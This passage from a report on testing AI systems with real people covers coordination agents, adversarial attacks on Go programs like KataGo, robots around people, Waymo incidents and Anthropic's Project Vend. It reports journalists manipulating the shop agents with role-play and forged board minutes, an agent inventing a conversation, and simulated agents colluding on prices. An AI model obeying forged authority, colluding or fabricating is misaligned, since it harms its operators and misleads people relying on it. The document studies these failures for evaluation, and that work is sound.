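A month later, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Its agent trained with partners of different skill levels in computer-generated kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating the partner's moves. Then 73 people played short games with this agent and five rivals in two Overcooked kitchens. Both kitchens were new to the agent, but four of the rivals had trained in them.

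The new agent still scored highest in both, as it had in cross-play and with a model of human players. People rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating and obstructive. Playing with people in an unfamiliar kitchen is a harder test than the other two, and closer to what a useful assistant would face, since a person's kitchen is unlikely to be the one the system trained in.

### Rankings with artificial and human partners

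In all five studies that tested a new method with both artificial partners and people, the same method came first with both. That is encouraging for developers who can't afford frequent human tests, but the published agreement probably overstates how reliable the simulated rankings are. Each winner was the researchers' own method, and a method that beat its rivals in simulation and then failed with people would be less likely to appear in a paper.

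Even when tests with artificial and human partners agree on the winner, they may differ on the size of its lead. Tests with artificial partners greatly understated the advantage of other-play in Hanabi. They overstated the advantage of training with a human model in Overcooked, and apparently PIP's advantage too. The rest of the ranking may also be wrong. In two other games, Yang and colleagues found that GAMMA beat GOAT with artificial partners, the reverse of their order in the burrito kitchen.

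Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, write that the ability of cross-play rankings to predict results with people is "rarely tested directly". In October 2026, they described plans to test this in a study of 100 people. The game is Lunar Lander, in which one partner controls a spacecraft's main engine, the other controls its side thrusters, and neither can land it alone.

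The researchers trained their own agent with partners that had human limitations. They gave these partners reaction delays and made them miss small changes in speed and angle, rather than having them imitate recorded games. The limited partners played more like people in some respects. People playing alone pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, compared with 1.62 for the limited partners and 6.12 for ordinary agents. But people took about 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, roughly twice as long as either kind of agent.

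In cross-play, the new agent averaged 251 points, almost the same as agents trained with a population (252) or through fictitious co-play (244). A fourth agent, which had learned alongside its partner, averaged 228. If people in the planned study do clearly better with one of the top three, that will reveal an important difference that did not show up in cross-play.

### Short games and lasting teams

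These tests measure first encounters. Games lasted one minute in Kang and colleagues' study and two minutes in Yang and colleagues', and each person soon moved on to another agent. Even someone who played with the same method several times in the state-blocking study could have played with versions from different training runs, which behaved differently.

A longer test might change the ranking. In the red and blue example, a newcomer who sees whether the first choice was right knows the code from then on. The expected total after *n* rounds is 50 + 100(*n* − 1) with the private code and 90*n* with a partner that points. Pointing scores higher in a single round, by 90 to 50, but the two are level at 450 after five rounds, and the private code is ahead after that.

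An agent's real habits are harder to learn than a two-colour code, but people do learn them. Carroll and colleagues saw people adapt within a single game, and they think this helped the self-play agents most, because those agents had more peculiar habits to learn. Short tests may therefore exaggerate the long-term advantage of agents designed for strangers. Practice would help less with an agent that freezes in unfamiliar positions, since the person could only learn to avoid those positions.

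Dislike of an agent could also matter more over time. Paid participants have a reason to finish a game with an irritating partner, and delays in the game have no consequences outside it. At work, people can often stop cooperating. Simmons and colleagues cite research in which human operators took back large parts of a shared task because they did not trust the automated partner or did not want to make the effort to predict it. To test whether this would happen with the agents in these studies, researchers would need to have the same people work with the same agent for weeks and let them choose how much to leave to it.

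## Human opponents who search for a weakness

People who learn a system's habits can work around them in a cooperative game or use them to win in a contest. A human opponent who loses can think about what happened and try something else, while a test against a fixed set of familiar opponents measures only a system's average performance.

### How a 99% win rate can collapse

Suppose a program wins 99.9% of ordinary games, but one trick beats it 90% of the time. At first, few opponents know the trick.

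| Share of games in which the opponent uses the trick | Program's win rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 100% | 10% |

The program is the same in every row. Against an opponent who knew the trick, it had a 10% chance of winning from the start. A long test might not have revealed this. If players stumble on the trick in one game in 10,000, a test of 1,000 games has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999 to the thousandth power). Even if the trick came up once, the loss would look like bad luck until someone tried it again.

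Game theorists call the worst-case measure exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for *n* players as

exploitability = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [max uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)]

Here uᵢ(π) is player *i*'s expected payoff when everyone follows the strategies π, π₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies, and the maximum is over every strategy π′ᵢ that player *i* could switch to. Exploitability is the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, if two copies of a program always play rock, they draw every game and score 0. Either could score 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 1, however well the program does against people who favor scissors.

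In a game as large as Go, nobody can compute the best reply to a system's play, so researchers freeze the system and train an opponent to beat it. The system is at least as exploitable as that opponent's win rate shows. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such opponents beat agents for the fighting game Street Fighter 91% to 96% of the time.

### Dota 2 programs open to the public

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a program for the one-on-one version of Dota 2, a fantasy battle game. The program learned mainly by playing itself, and OpenAI tracked its progress by having versions play each other. In August 2017 it played professionals. One top player lost all ten of his games. Another, Sumail, lost all six and called the program unbeatable, though he won two of three against the previous day's version. Only one professional, Pajkatt, had beaten an official version that week,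 by buying a healing item unusually early. OpenAI added that purchase to the training games, and further self-play fixed the problem.

OpenAI then invited players at a tournament to beat the program by any means, and they played more than 1,000 games. Some repeatedly lured the computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map until the program's defensive tower fell. Others bought items that made them faster than the program and got an early kill. A third approach was to land several hits with a difficult spell in the opening moments, which took a lot of skill. OpenAI did not report how often each approach worked. It thought retraining could fix all these weaknesses, but it was already turning to the five-against-five game.

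The five-player system, OpenAI Five, lost to professionals in 2018. OpenAI blamed bugs and too little training. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions twice in a row. OpenAI still didn't know whether clever strategies could beat it, so the company let anyone play against OpenAI Five for four days.

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that the bot lost 42 competitive games, a win rate of 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games the bot won, according to Packt Hub (2019), and without those its win rate is 99.0%. The first human win came after 459 games, GamesBeat reports.

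One team won ten games and three others each won three in a row, so four teams account for at least 19 of the 42 losses. They may have been very good, or they may have found a strategy that worked repeatedly. An unsigned article, *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*, attributes the ten wins to split-pushing, which means attacking in several places instead of meeting the other team in one big fight. The event ended before anyone could learn how far the approach would spread or whether retraining would stop it.

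### AlphaStar's live loss

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a system for the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained it in a league, a growing population of agents, some of which were trained to beat particular rivals. In December 2018, the system won all ten of its test matches against two professionals, TLO and MaNa.

The professionals had little chance to exploit what they learned in those matches, because they faced a different league agent each time. In a live game the next month, MaNa beat a new agent. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) explains that he scouted carefully, saw that the agent was massing one type of unit and built an overpowering army of another type.

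MaNa's one win against AlphaStar is not enough to show that he had worked out how to beat it. The losing agent was a prototype that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map as people do. DeepMind's internal rating still put it almost level with agents that could see the whole map, so the loss was hard to predict from the rating. DeepMind's account doesn't mention a rematch after retraining.

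DeepMind hoped that league training would produce more reliable strategies. It may help, but in the Street Fighter experiments, league-trained agents still lost 94% of the time to an opponent trained to beat them.

### A blind spot in Go programs

Go provides the strongest evidence that such weaknesses can be found without a live opponent. Two players place stones on a grid, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned through self-play and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues used an automated search to find a weakness in it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo since 2019, apparently without exploiting that weakness.

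The researchers trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's next move. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. After blocking that trick, the researchers searched for another weakness and found a more serious one.

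The second adversary sets up a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move, enough for KataGo to play well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary ranked at about novice level on a public server and lost to a novice on the research team.

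Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the trick without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional would almost never lose with that advantage. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

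Idealized self-play leads to strategies that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers only some of the possible positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later research on defences, KataGo's developer explains that rings are rare in self-play and come in a huge number of variants. The program's training on ordinary fights doesn't seem to carry over to them.

### Attempts to fix it

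In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against an updated version that used only modest look-ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 steps using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new adversaries against each. In the table, KataGo or its replacement used 65,536 steps of look-ahead per move against the new adversaries.

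| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Pelrine's attempts to copy an attack |
|---|---|---|
| More practice from ring positions | 56% | Won on the third try against an earlier version, at 4,096 steps |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | None reported |
| A different kind of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% | Won at 65,536 steps |

The defences made attacks harder and meant they required more computation. According to *Beyond the Board*, one new adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 steps but only 27% at 65,536. Retraining also worked well against attacks the program had already faced. After nine rounds, it lost only a few percent of its games to those adversaries. But it had not learned to defend against this kind of attack in general, even though to people the new rings look much like the old ones and are about as easy to defend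 against.

Retraining did fix a narrower weakness, against a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger. Tseng and colleagues paid a professional, Ryan Li, to play their transformer program. He won with this opening, then lost after agreeing to avoid it. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until its developers added positions from the opening to its training. Adding examples may fix one sequence of moves but not a mistake that can recur in many forms.

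*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that a network mixing two designs lost to the original attack less often than a standard one. In August 2026, KataGo also began using transformers for its practice games. Its announcements report greater strength but no test against the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues' transformer failed, so the change may not have fixed the weakness. KataGo's published ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, since they come from games against other versions of KataGo.

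### Opponents who adjust during a match

People can sometimes beat a strong program without exploiting a blind spot. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says he lost the first game badly and then changed his plan. He opened the second with the Flying Dagger, which settles a large area early and leaves less room for a comeback, and won by 4.5 points. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5 points.

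Shin seems to have protected his head start without relying on a blind spot, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Three games are also too few to tell learning from luck. Still, someone who saw only the first game would have badly underestimated his chances in the other two.

Robots that play sports also give people a chance to adjust. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, described in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), won 45% of its matches. It beat every beginner, 55% of the intermediate players and none of the advanced ones, so the overall figure depends heavily on whom the researchers recruited. The researchers suspect that people spent the first game getting used to the robot, an unfamiliar paddle and the pressure of competition. If so, the robot would look better in a single game than in a longer match.

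*Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and Torrente, 2026) describes a much stronger robot, Sony AI's Ace, which beat eight of nine professionals in spring 2026, including the Olympic medalist Miu Hirano. This is an impressive result against some of the people best able to find a weakness, but it doesn't show how the same professionals would do after a month of practice against Ace.

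### What live opponents add to automated search

The Go research suggests that automated search can be better than people at finding a weakness, although people can be better at reusing it. KataGo's professional users had missed the ring trick for years. But once Pelrine had seen it, he could adapt it to other programs, including Leela Zero, which the original adversary beat in only 6.1% of games. Pelrine also found the transformer the easiest of the defended programs to beat, while training the adversary that beat it took about 409 days of computing on one graphics processor.

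People don't always generalize so easily. Another version of the ring attack took Pelrine more than 20 attempts, even with KataGo at only 512 steps. He could copy a different trick, luring KataGo into giving away two stones, only when KataGo barely looked ahead. An automated adversary won 91% of games with that trick at 512 steps, probably because it could control KataGo's attention more precisely.

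A human opponent may also have goals other than winning. Pelrine gave a program nine extra stones and still won, which showed how severe its weakness was. An adversary trained to win would not learn to give this handicap, because it only makes winning harder. Outside games, a customer may try to talk a shop's AI agent into a bad deal for fun. An automated search could pursue the same goals, but someone would first have to think of them and define a score for them.

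People also share what they find. As online Go players discovered new kinds of ring, KataGo's developer added them to its training, so sharing also helped the defence. Automated adversaries could share tricks too, if a developer set them up to. In a short trial whose participants never talk to each other, a trick that beats the system 90% of the time may show up as one strange loss.

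## Robots and vehicles that share space with people

Robots and driverless vehicles share floors, workbenches and roads with people, who can get hurt. People may step aside, reach across, hesitate or not notice the machine at all. They respond to what a robot does, often within a second, and rarely announce what they intend.

The risk of injury also limits testing. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) describes a collection of 4,427 robot paths, of which only 182 are real. For safety and ethical reasons, researchers can collect dangerous paths only in simulation. They often replace the person with recorded human movements, computer-generated movements, or a program that reacts to the robot according to rules.

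### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described what happens when a robot's planning software ignores people's willingness to make way. Suppose three people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. This leaves four gaps of about 63 centimetres each, but the robot needs 1 metre. If the software treats the people's paths as fixed, it finds no safe way forward, and the robot stops or swerves away. Yet two neighbours would only have to move about 19 centimetres each to let it through.

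Better prediction does not solve this, as Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows. The software chooses the robot path *r* with the lowest expected cost:

J(r) = ∫ c(r, p) P(p | z) dp

Here *p* is the paths of all the people, *z* is what the robot has observed so far, and *c* is a cost that combines route length with penalties for collisions. If the robot knew people's exact paths, the integral would reduce to the cost of fitting a route between them. Each extra person leaves less free space, so the lowest possible cost rises with the size of the crowd. Uncertainty about where people will go makes this problem worse, but even perfect prediction would not solve it. The mistake is to predict people's paths, P(p | z), as if they did not depend on what the robot does.

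One remedy would be to assume that everyone gets out of the robot's way, but Trautman argues that this would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous. He instead predicts the robot's path and the people's paths together. His model starts with a separate prediction for each and multiplies them by a factor that makes near-collisions unlikely. For two walkers a distance *d* apart, the factor is

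1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where α sets the strength of the effect and *h* its range. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two walkers would collide, 0.40 when they are *h* apart and 0.87 at twice that distance. In the most likely combinations of paths, everyone bends a little. If someone refuses to give way, the robot's observations of that person eventually outweigh the assumption of cooperation, and it goes around.

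Trautman tested this in 488 runs among diners in a university cafeteria. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version of the model did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted people's movements but not their cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. One robot without a model of cooperation hit a wall while trying to make way for people, who were passing between one another.

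### Recorded pedestrians

Testing a robot against a recording of a crowd repeats the planner's mistake of assuming that people don't react to the robot. Recorded pedestrians walk straight into a robot that real people would have stepped around, so a robot that reasonably expects some cooperation fails. The test may also pass a robot that cuts people off, because the recording can't show them stopping short.

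*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turned walking-tour videos from 29 cities into a simulator in which pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. A simulated robot sent along the route of the person holding the camera hit a pedestrian in 21% of episodes, although the people filming presumably hit no one. The robot's bulk and errors in reconstructing the street probably explain some of these collisions, but the result illustrates how poorly an ordinary walk can score in such a test.

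Recordings nevertheless worked well for training. A robot controller trained on 33.8 hours of them succeeded in 81.2% of 160 scenarios in a different simulator, where pedestrians do react. Two controllers trained in the same streets, each with a different kind of reactive simulated pedestrian, succeeded in 58.1% and 70.0%. Wang and colleagues then tested a four-legged robot in scripted encounters with live people. The controller trained on recordings succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 15 for the better of the two alternatives and 8 for a standard planner. The difference between 19 and 15 could easily be due to chance.

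Wang and colleagues suggest that recordings preserve rare patterns of movement that behaviour models smooth out. Another possible reason is that recorded pedestrians never yield, so the robot has to learn to do all the avoiding itself, which is a safe habit around people who do yield. The habit might fail in a dense crowd, because the training videos had an average of 2.5 pedestrians in view, which usually left room to pass.

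The recordings were less useful as a test. On unseen recordings, the controller trained with recorded pedestrians scored 91.4% and its closest rival 90.0%, but in the reactive simulator they were 11 points apart. *RESONATE* (2026) points out that pedestrians in reactive simulators still follow behaviour models instead of reacting as real people would, and proposes a shared set of repeated real-world trials.

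### Robot arms and a generated person

Many recent robot arms run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models, and a third system that learns by imitating demonstrations, on 13 simulated tasks involving a person. Another AI model generated the person's movements from written descriptions.

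| Simulated person's role | What the robot has to do | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor | Follow gestures or demonstrations | 53.3% |
| Collaborator | Hand over or jointly move objects | 50.0% |
| Intruder | Stay safe and recover when the person interferes | 10.0% |

All three systems scored 10% with the intruder, although they carried out the steps of those tasks in the right order. They often continued with the original plan after the interruption, which brought the arm dangerously close to the person.

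Liu and colleagues fixed the intruder's movements in advance and used the same ones for every system. This makes the comparison fair, but it means the intruder can't flinch or back away when the arm swings round. The 10% is therefore a poor estimate of how the robots would do with real people, and the researchers warn against treating the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation.

They also ran 30 trials on a physical arm. After training on 20 real demonstrations per task, the arm succeeded in 3 trials. When it trained on the benchmark's simulated data before the real demonstrations, it succeeded in 13. On the task that involved interference, successes rose from 0 to 4 out of 10. Like recorded pedestrians, generated people seem more useful for practice than for predicting what will happen with real people.

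### Working beside a live person

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used live people for both training and testing. They recorded 164 hours of a person working with a two-armed robot that someone else controlled remotely. They trained models on the recordings and tested them on six tasks, with 20 trials for each combination of task, model and training data. The same operator played the human part in all the main trials, following a set procedure.

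At each step of a task, the researchers checked whether the robot moved the object correctly, acted at the right time or on the right cue, and avoided touching the person or anything the person held. A trial succeeded only if every step passed all three checks. Scoring the checks separately can show that a robot avoids contact with people even if it often fails at the task. In a waste-sorting task, the better model succeeded in only 65% of trials, but it backed away all 43 times the operator's arm entered its working area. It also yielded in all 49 such cases in a packing task. Even so, with no collisions in 92 conflicts, the true collision rate could be about 3%, which would be worrying for someone who worked beside the robot all day.

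The robot's behavior depended heavily on how people behaved during training. In an early version, the people controlling the robot only paused when the other person came close, and the trained robot often collided with that person. Once the controllers pulled the robot's arms back instead, the robot learned to do the same. When the person always pointed immediately after the instruction, the robot learned to start too early. After the researchers varied the delay, up to 30 seconds, the robot would wait as long as four minutes for a gesture.

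On that food-storage task, the model trained only on data with a person present succeeded in 70% of trials when someone pointed. When nobody was there, the robot kept waiting for a gesture, so the researchers couldn't measure its success rate. Testing the robot alone would have missed its ability to do the task with a person.

The better model's average success across the six tasks also fell from 75.8% to 65.0% when the operator wore unfamiliar colours, and to 64.2% with new operators of different builds. The extra failures came mostly from clumsy handling, although the models also misread more pointing gestures from new people. In a separate test with two people sorting waste, the robot avoided 44 of 46 possible collisions. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time.

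### Handing tools to newcomers

The operators in Song and colleagues' study followed instructions, but newcomers have to guess how a robot needs them to behave. In *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people, most with little experience of robots, assembled a radio with help from a robot arm. The arm had to infer from their actions when to fetch a part or hand over a tool.

The model behind the arm predicts 16 short movements at a time and carries out some of them before it checks the cameras again. A single block of movements in the training demonstrations can begin while the robot is waiting and end with it offering a screwdriver, so the model can learn to start a handover before the person has put out a hand. If it checks the cameras more often, it makes fewer false starts but moves less smoothly. Xu and colleagues' alternative is "steering", in which extra software favours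 movements that keep the robot near its waiting position.

Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. One checked its cameras after every 4 movements, or about every quarter of a second. The other checked after every 12, or about every 0.8 seconds, and used steering. The researchers separately counted mistakes, which the robot recovered from by itself, and failures, which required someone to reset it. The steered version made more mistakes but had fewer failures and finished sooner. It also bumped participants' outstretched hands eight times, compared with once for the other version (an average of 0.5 and 0.06 times per session). The researchers did not adjust their statistics for the number of measures they compared, so the evidence for this difference is only moderate.

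The team had seen no such bumps in 40 earlier runs of a simpler chair-assembly task. The radio task was longer and had more handovers, so the two sets of runs aren't directly comparable. But most of the bumps seem to have happened because participants held their hands higher than the people in the training demonstrations had, near the edge of the cameras' view. The team's own tests could easily miss this problem.

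Most of the bumps were light touches. Nobody was injured, and nobody described the bumps as uncomfortable in interviews. Eleven of the 16 participants preferred the steered version, mostly because it was smoother and faster, so a developer who relied on preference would have chosen the robot that hit people more often.

### When a robot asks for help

A robot can also depend on a remote operator. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an exploring robot to alert its operator when help was likely to be useful. The operator could respond by marking a point for the robot to go to. They compared this method with a simple rule that sent an alert whenever the robot stopped or made no progress. They tested both with simulated operators, then with 20 people supervising a four-legged robot outdoors.

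| Measure | Simulated novices, rule | Simulated novices, learned | Live people, rule | Live people, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 190 | 217 | 596 | 678 |
| Area explored per alert (m²) | 4.7 | 16.7 | 49.8 | 73.1 |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | 100.6 | 41.2 | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The learned method increased the area explored by 14% with both simulated novices and live people, so the simulation predicted the main benefit accurately. The method's other advantages were smaller with live people. Area per alert rose about 3.6-fold in simulation but only 1.5-fold with live people, and the improvement in recovery time was no longer distinguishable from chance. The environments differed, which may explain part of this. Jiang and colleagues note that their simulated operators answered every alert at once, whereas real operators may respond late or ignore some alerts.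 The live operators also had to check objects that the robot had detected, and they reported a lower workload with the learned alerts.

Testing with real people instead of simulated ones can also show whether a robot is useful. In *PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark of household chores from Meta, people worked with an AI partner in a simulated home. They needed about 1.1 times as many steps as people working alone, so by that measure the AI made them less efficient. They also needed 1.5 times as many steps as two people working together. A test with only simulated people could not have shown that the AI made people less efficient, because it would not have measured how well real people do alone.

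### Driverless cars

Driverless cars also rely on remote staff for help. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and cars run by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, stopped at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but some were delayed because requests surged and staff could not answer them quickly enough.

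Suppose 20 operators answer requests from cars, and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and the newest faces a delay of five minutes. A test with one car and an operator who always answers immediately would not reveal this delay.

Self-driving cars have also had trouble with school buses. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a bus that was doing this, then drove around the front of the bus and past it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation the following month. According to Waymo, the bus was partly blocking a driveway that the car was leaving, and the lights and stop sign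 weren't visible from there. A human driver there might have seen the school bus and children and guessed that it was best to wait.

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 similar cases that school year in which Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses, including some after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, but the district reported more violations afterwards. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry.

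Companies can fairly reply that they already test with people. Waymo stages encounters with hired pedestrians and cyclists on closed tracks, and it tests its cars in new cities with trained drivers at the wheel before running them without drivers. By July 2025, its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. Its own analysis of 56.7 million of those miles found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, so the cars' violations alone don't show that they are worse than human drivers.

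But actors in staged tests mostly do what the designers have thought of, and a cautious safety driver may take over before an awkward encounter ends. Even many staged tests can miss a rare mistake. If a car mishandled one stopped bus in 100, it would have about a 61% chance of handling 50 staged encounters without an error (0.99 to the fiftieth power). A fleet of such cars that met 10,000 stopped buses a year would then commit about 100 violations.

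## Deployed agents and the people around them

AI agents often edit files, send messages and place orders while nobody is watching. Some people instruct an agent, and some supervise it by approving its actions or stepping in when something goes wrong. Others are only affected by it, such as customers or strangers whose data it handles. An engineer may both instruct and supervise a coding agent. In an office shop that Claude ran, mostly different people filled these roles, and the customers caused much of the trouble.

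### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It searched the web for products, chose the stock, set prices and kept notes on its finances. Anthropic employees were its customers and talked to it on Slack, a messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesaler.

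Claudius quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, started offering pre-orders at a customer's suggestion, and refused requests for harmful substances. But it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, and its steepest loss came from selling cubes for less than it had paid.

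Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that employees made up about 99% of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A shop that gives everyone 25% off has to mark its goods up by a third to break even (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33).

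Some failures didn't depend on customers pressing for a bargain. On March 31, Claudius made up a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know why this happened.

### Better tools and new tricks

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes what happened after the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track customers and orders, and collect payment before buying. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

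Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it was a poor substitute for a human supervisor.

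It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from any one change, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together. Anthropic also says its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have helped the shop's profits even if Claudius had become no harder to persuade.

Some employees moved on to other tricks. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". When someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

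### Seventy journalists

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders try both versions of the shop. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that the first version was strict while only a handful of people could message it, and refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced that everything would be free for two hours. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut all prices to zero. It also bought and gave away a PlayStation and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

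The first version needed human approval for every purchase, so a person presumably approved the PlayStation. But that person was writing an article about the experiment and had little reason to protect the shop's profits.

The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, resisted for a while. Long then posted forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash the minutes looked fabricated, and Cash demanded confirmation from people who could verify the meeting. After the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long history of messages had filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once, making it easier for the model to lose track of its goals.

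Few shops have customers with this much time and skill, and Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. Still, a short test with a few polite customers would have made the shop look much safer than it was. Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses, and by June 2026 the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

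### The simulated shop

Project Vend followed Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had by then placed seven vending machines in offices to extend the test to the real world. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that a newer version of the simulation builds on lessons from real deployments and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each model runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the average final bank balance over five runs.

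Simulation can reveal failures that could not occur in the office shop, where Claudius had no rival shop to collude with. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a simulation in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another. They began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon sold below it.

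But nothing in Epoch AI's description resembles 140 messages about Soviet history or a forged set of board minutes. The refund demands come closest, but they are familiar enough that a programmer could easily anticipate them. A designer could add forged minutes now that Long has thought of them. Some failures also might not lower the score, since an agent that fixes prices or signs an illegal contract may end the year with more money.

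### A catalogue of 695 incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar breakdowns in two public collections of AI incidents. They found 695 incidents in which the trouble arose between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it. They define agents broadly, including chatbots and voice assistants.

They divided the incidents by how much autonomy the agent had. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each step. At high autonomy, the agent leads, and the user only delegates the task, approves proposals or observes. They then grouped the breakdowns into 12 kinds across three stages of interaction. An incident can appear in more than one row.

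| Stage | Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear role of the agent | 63 | 25 |
| During interaction | Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited view of what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| During interaction | Too little control | 45 | 36 |
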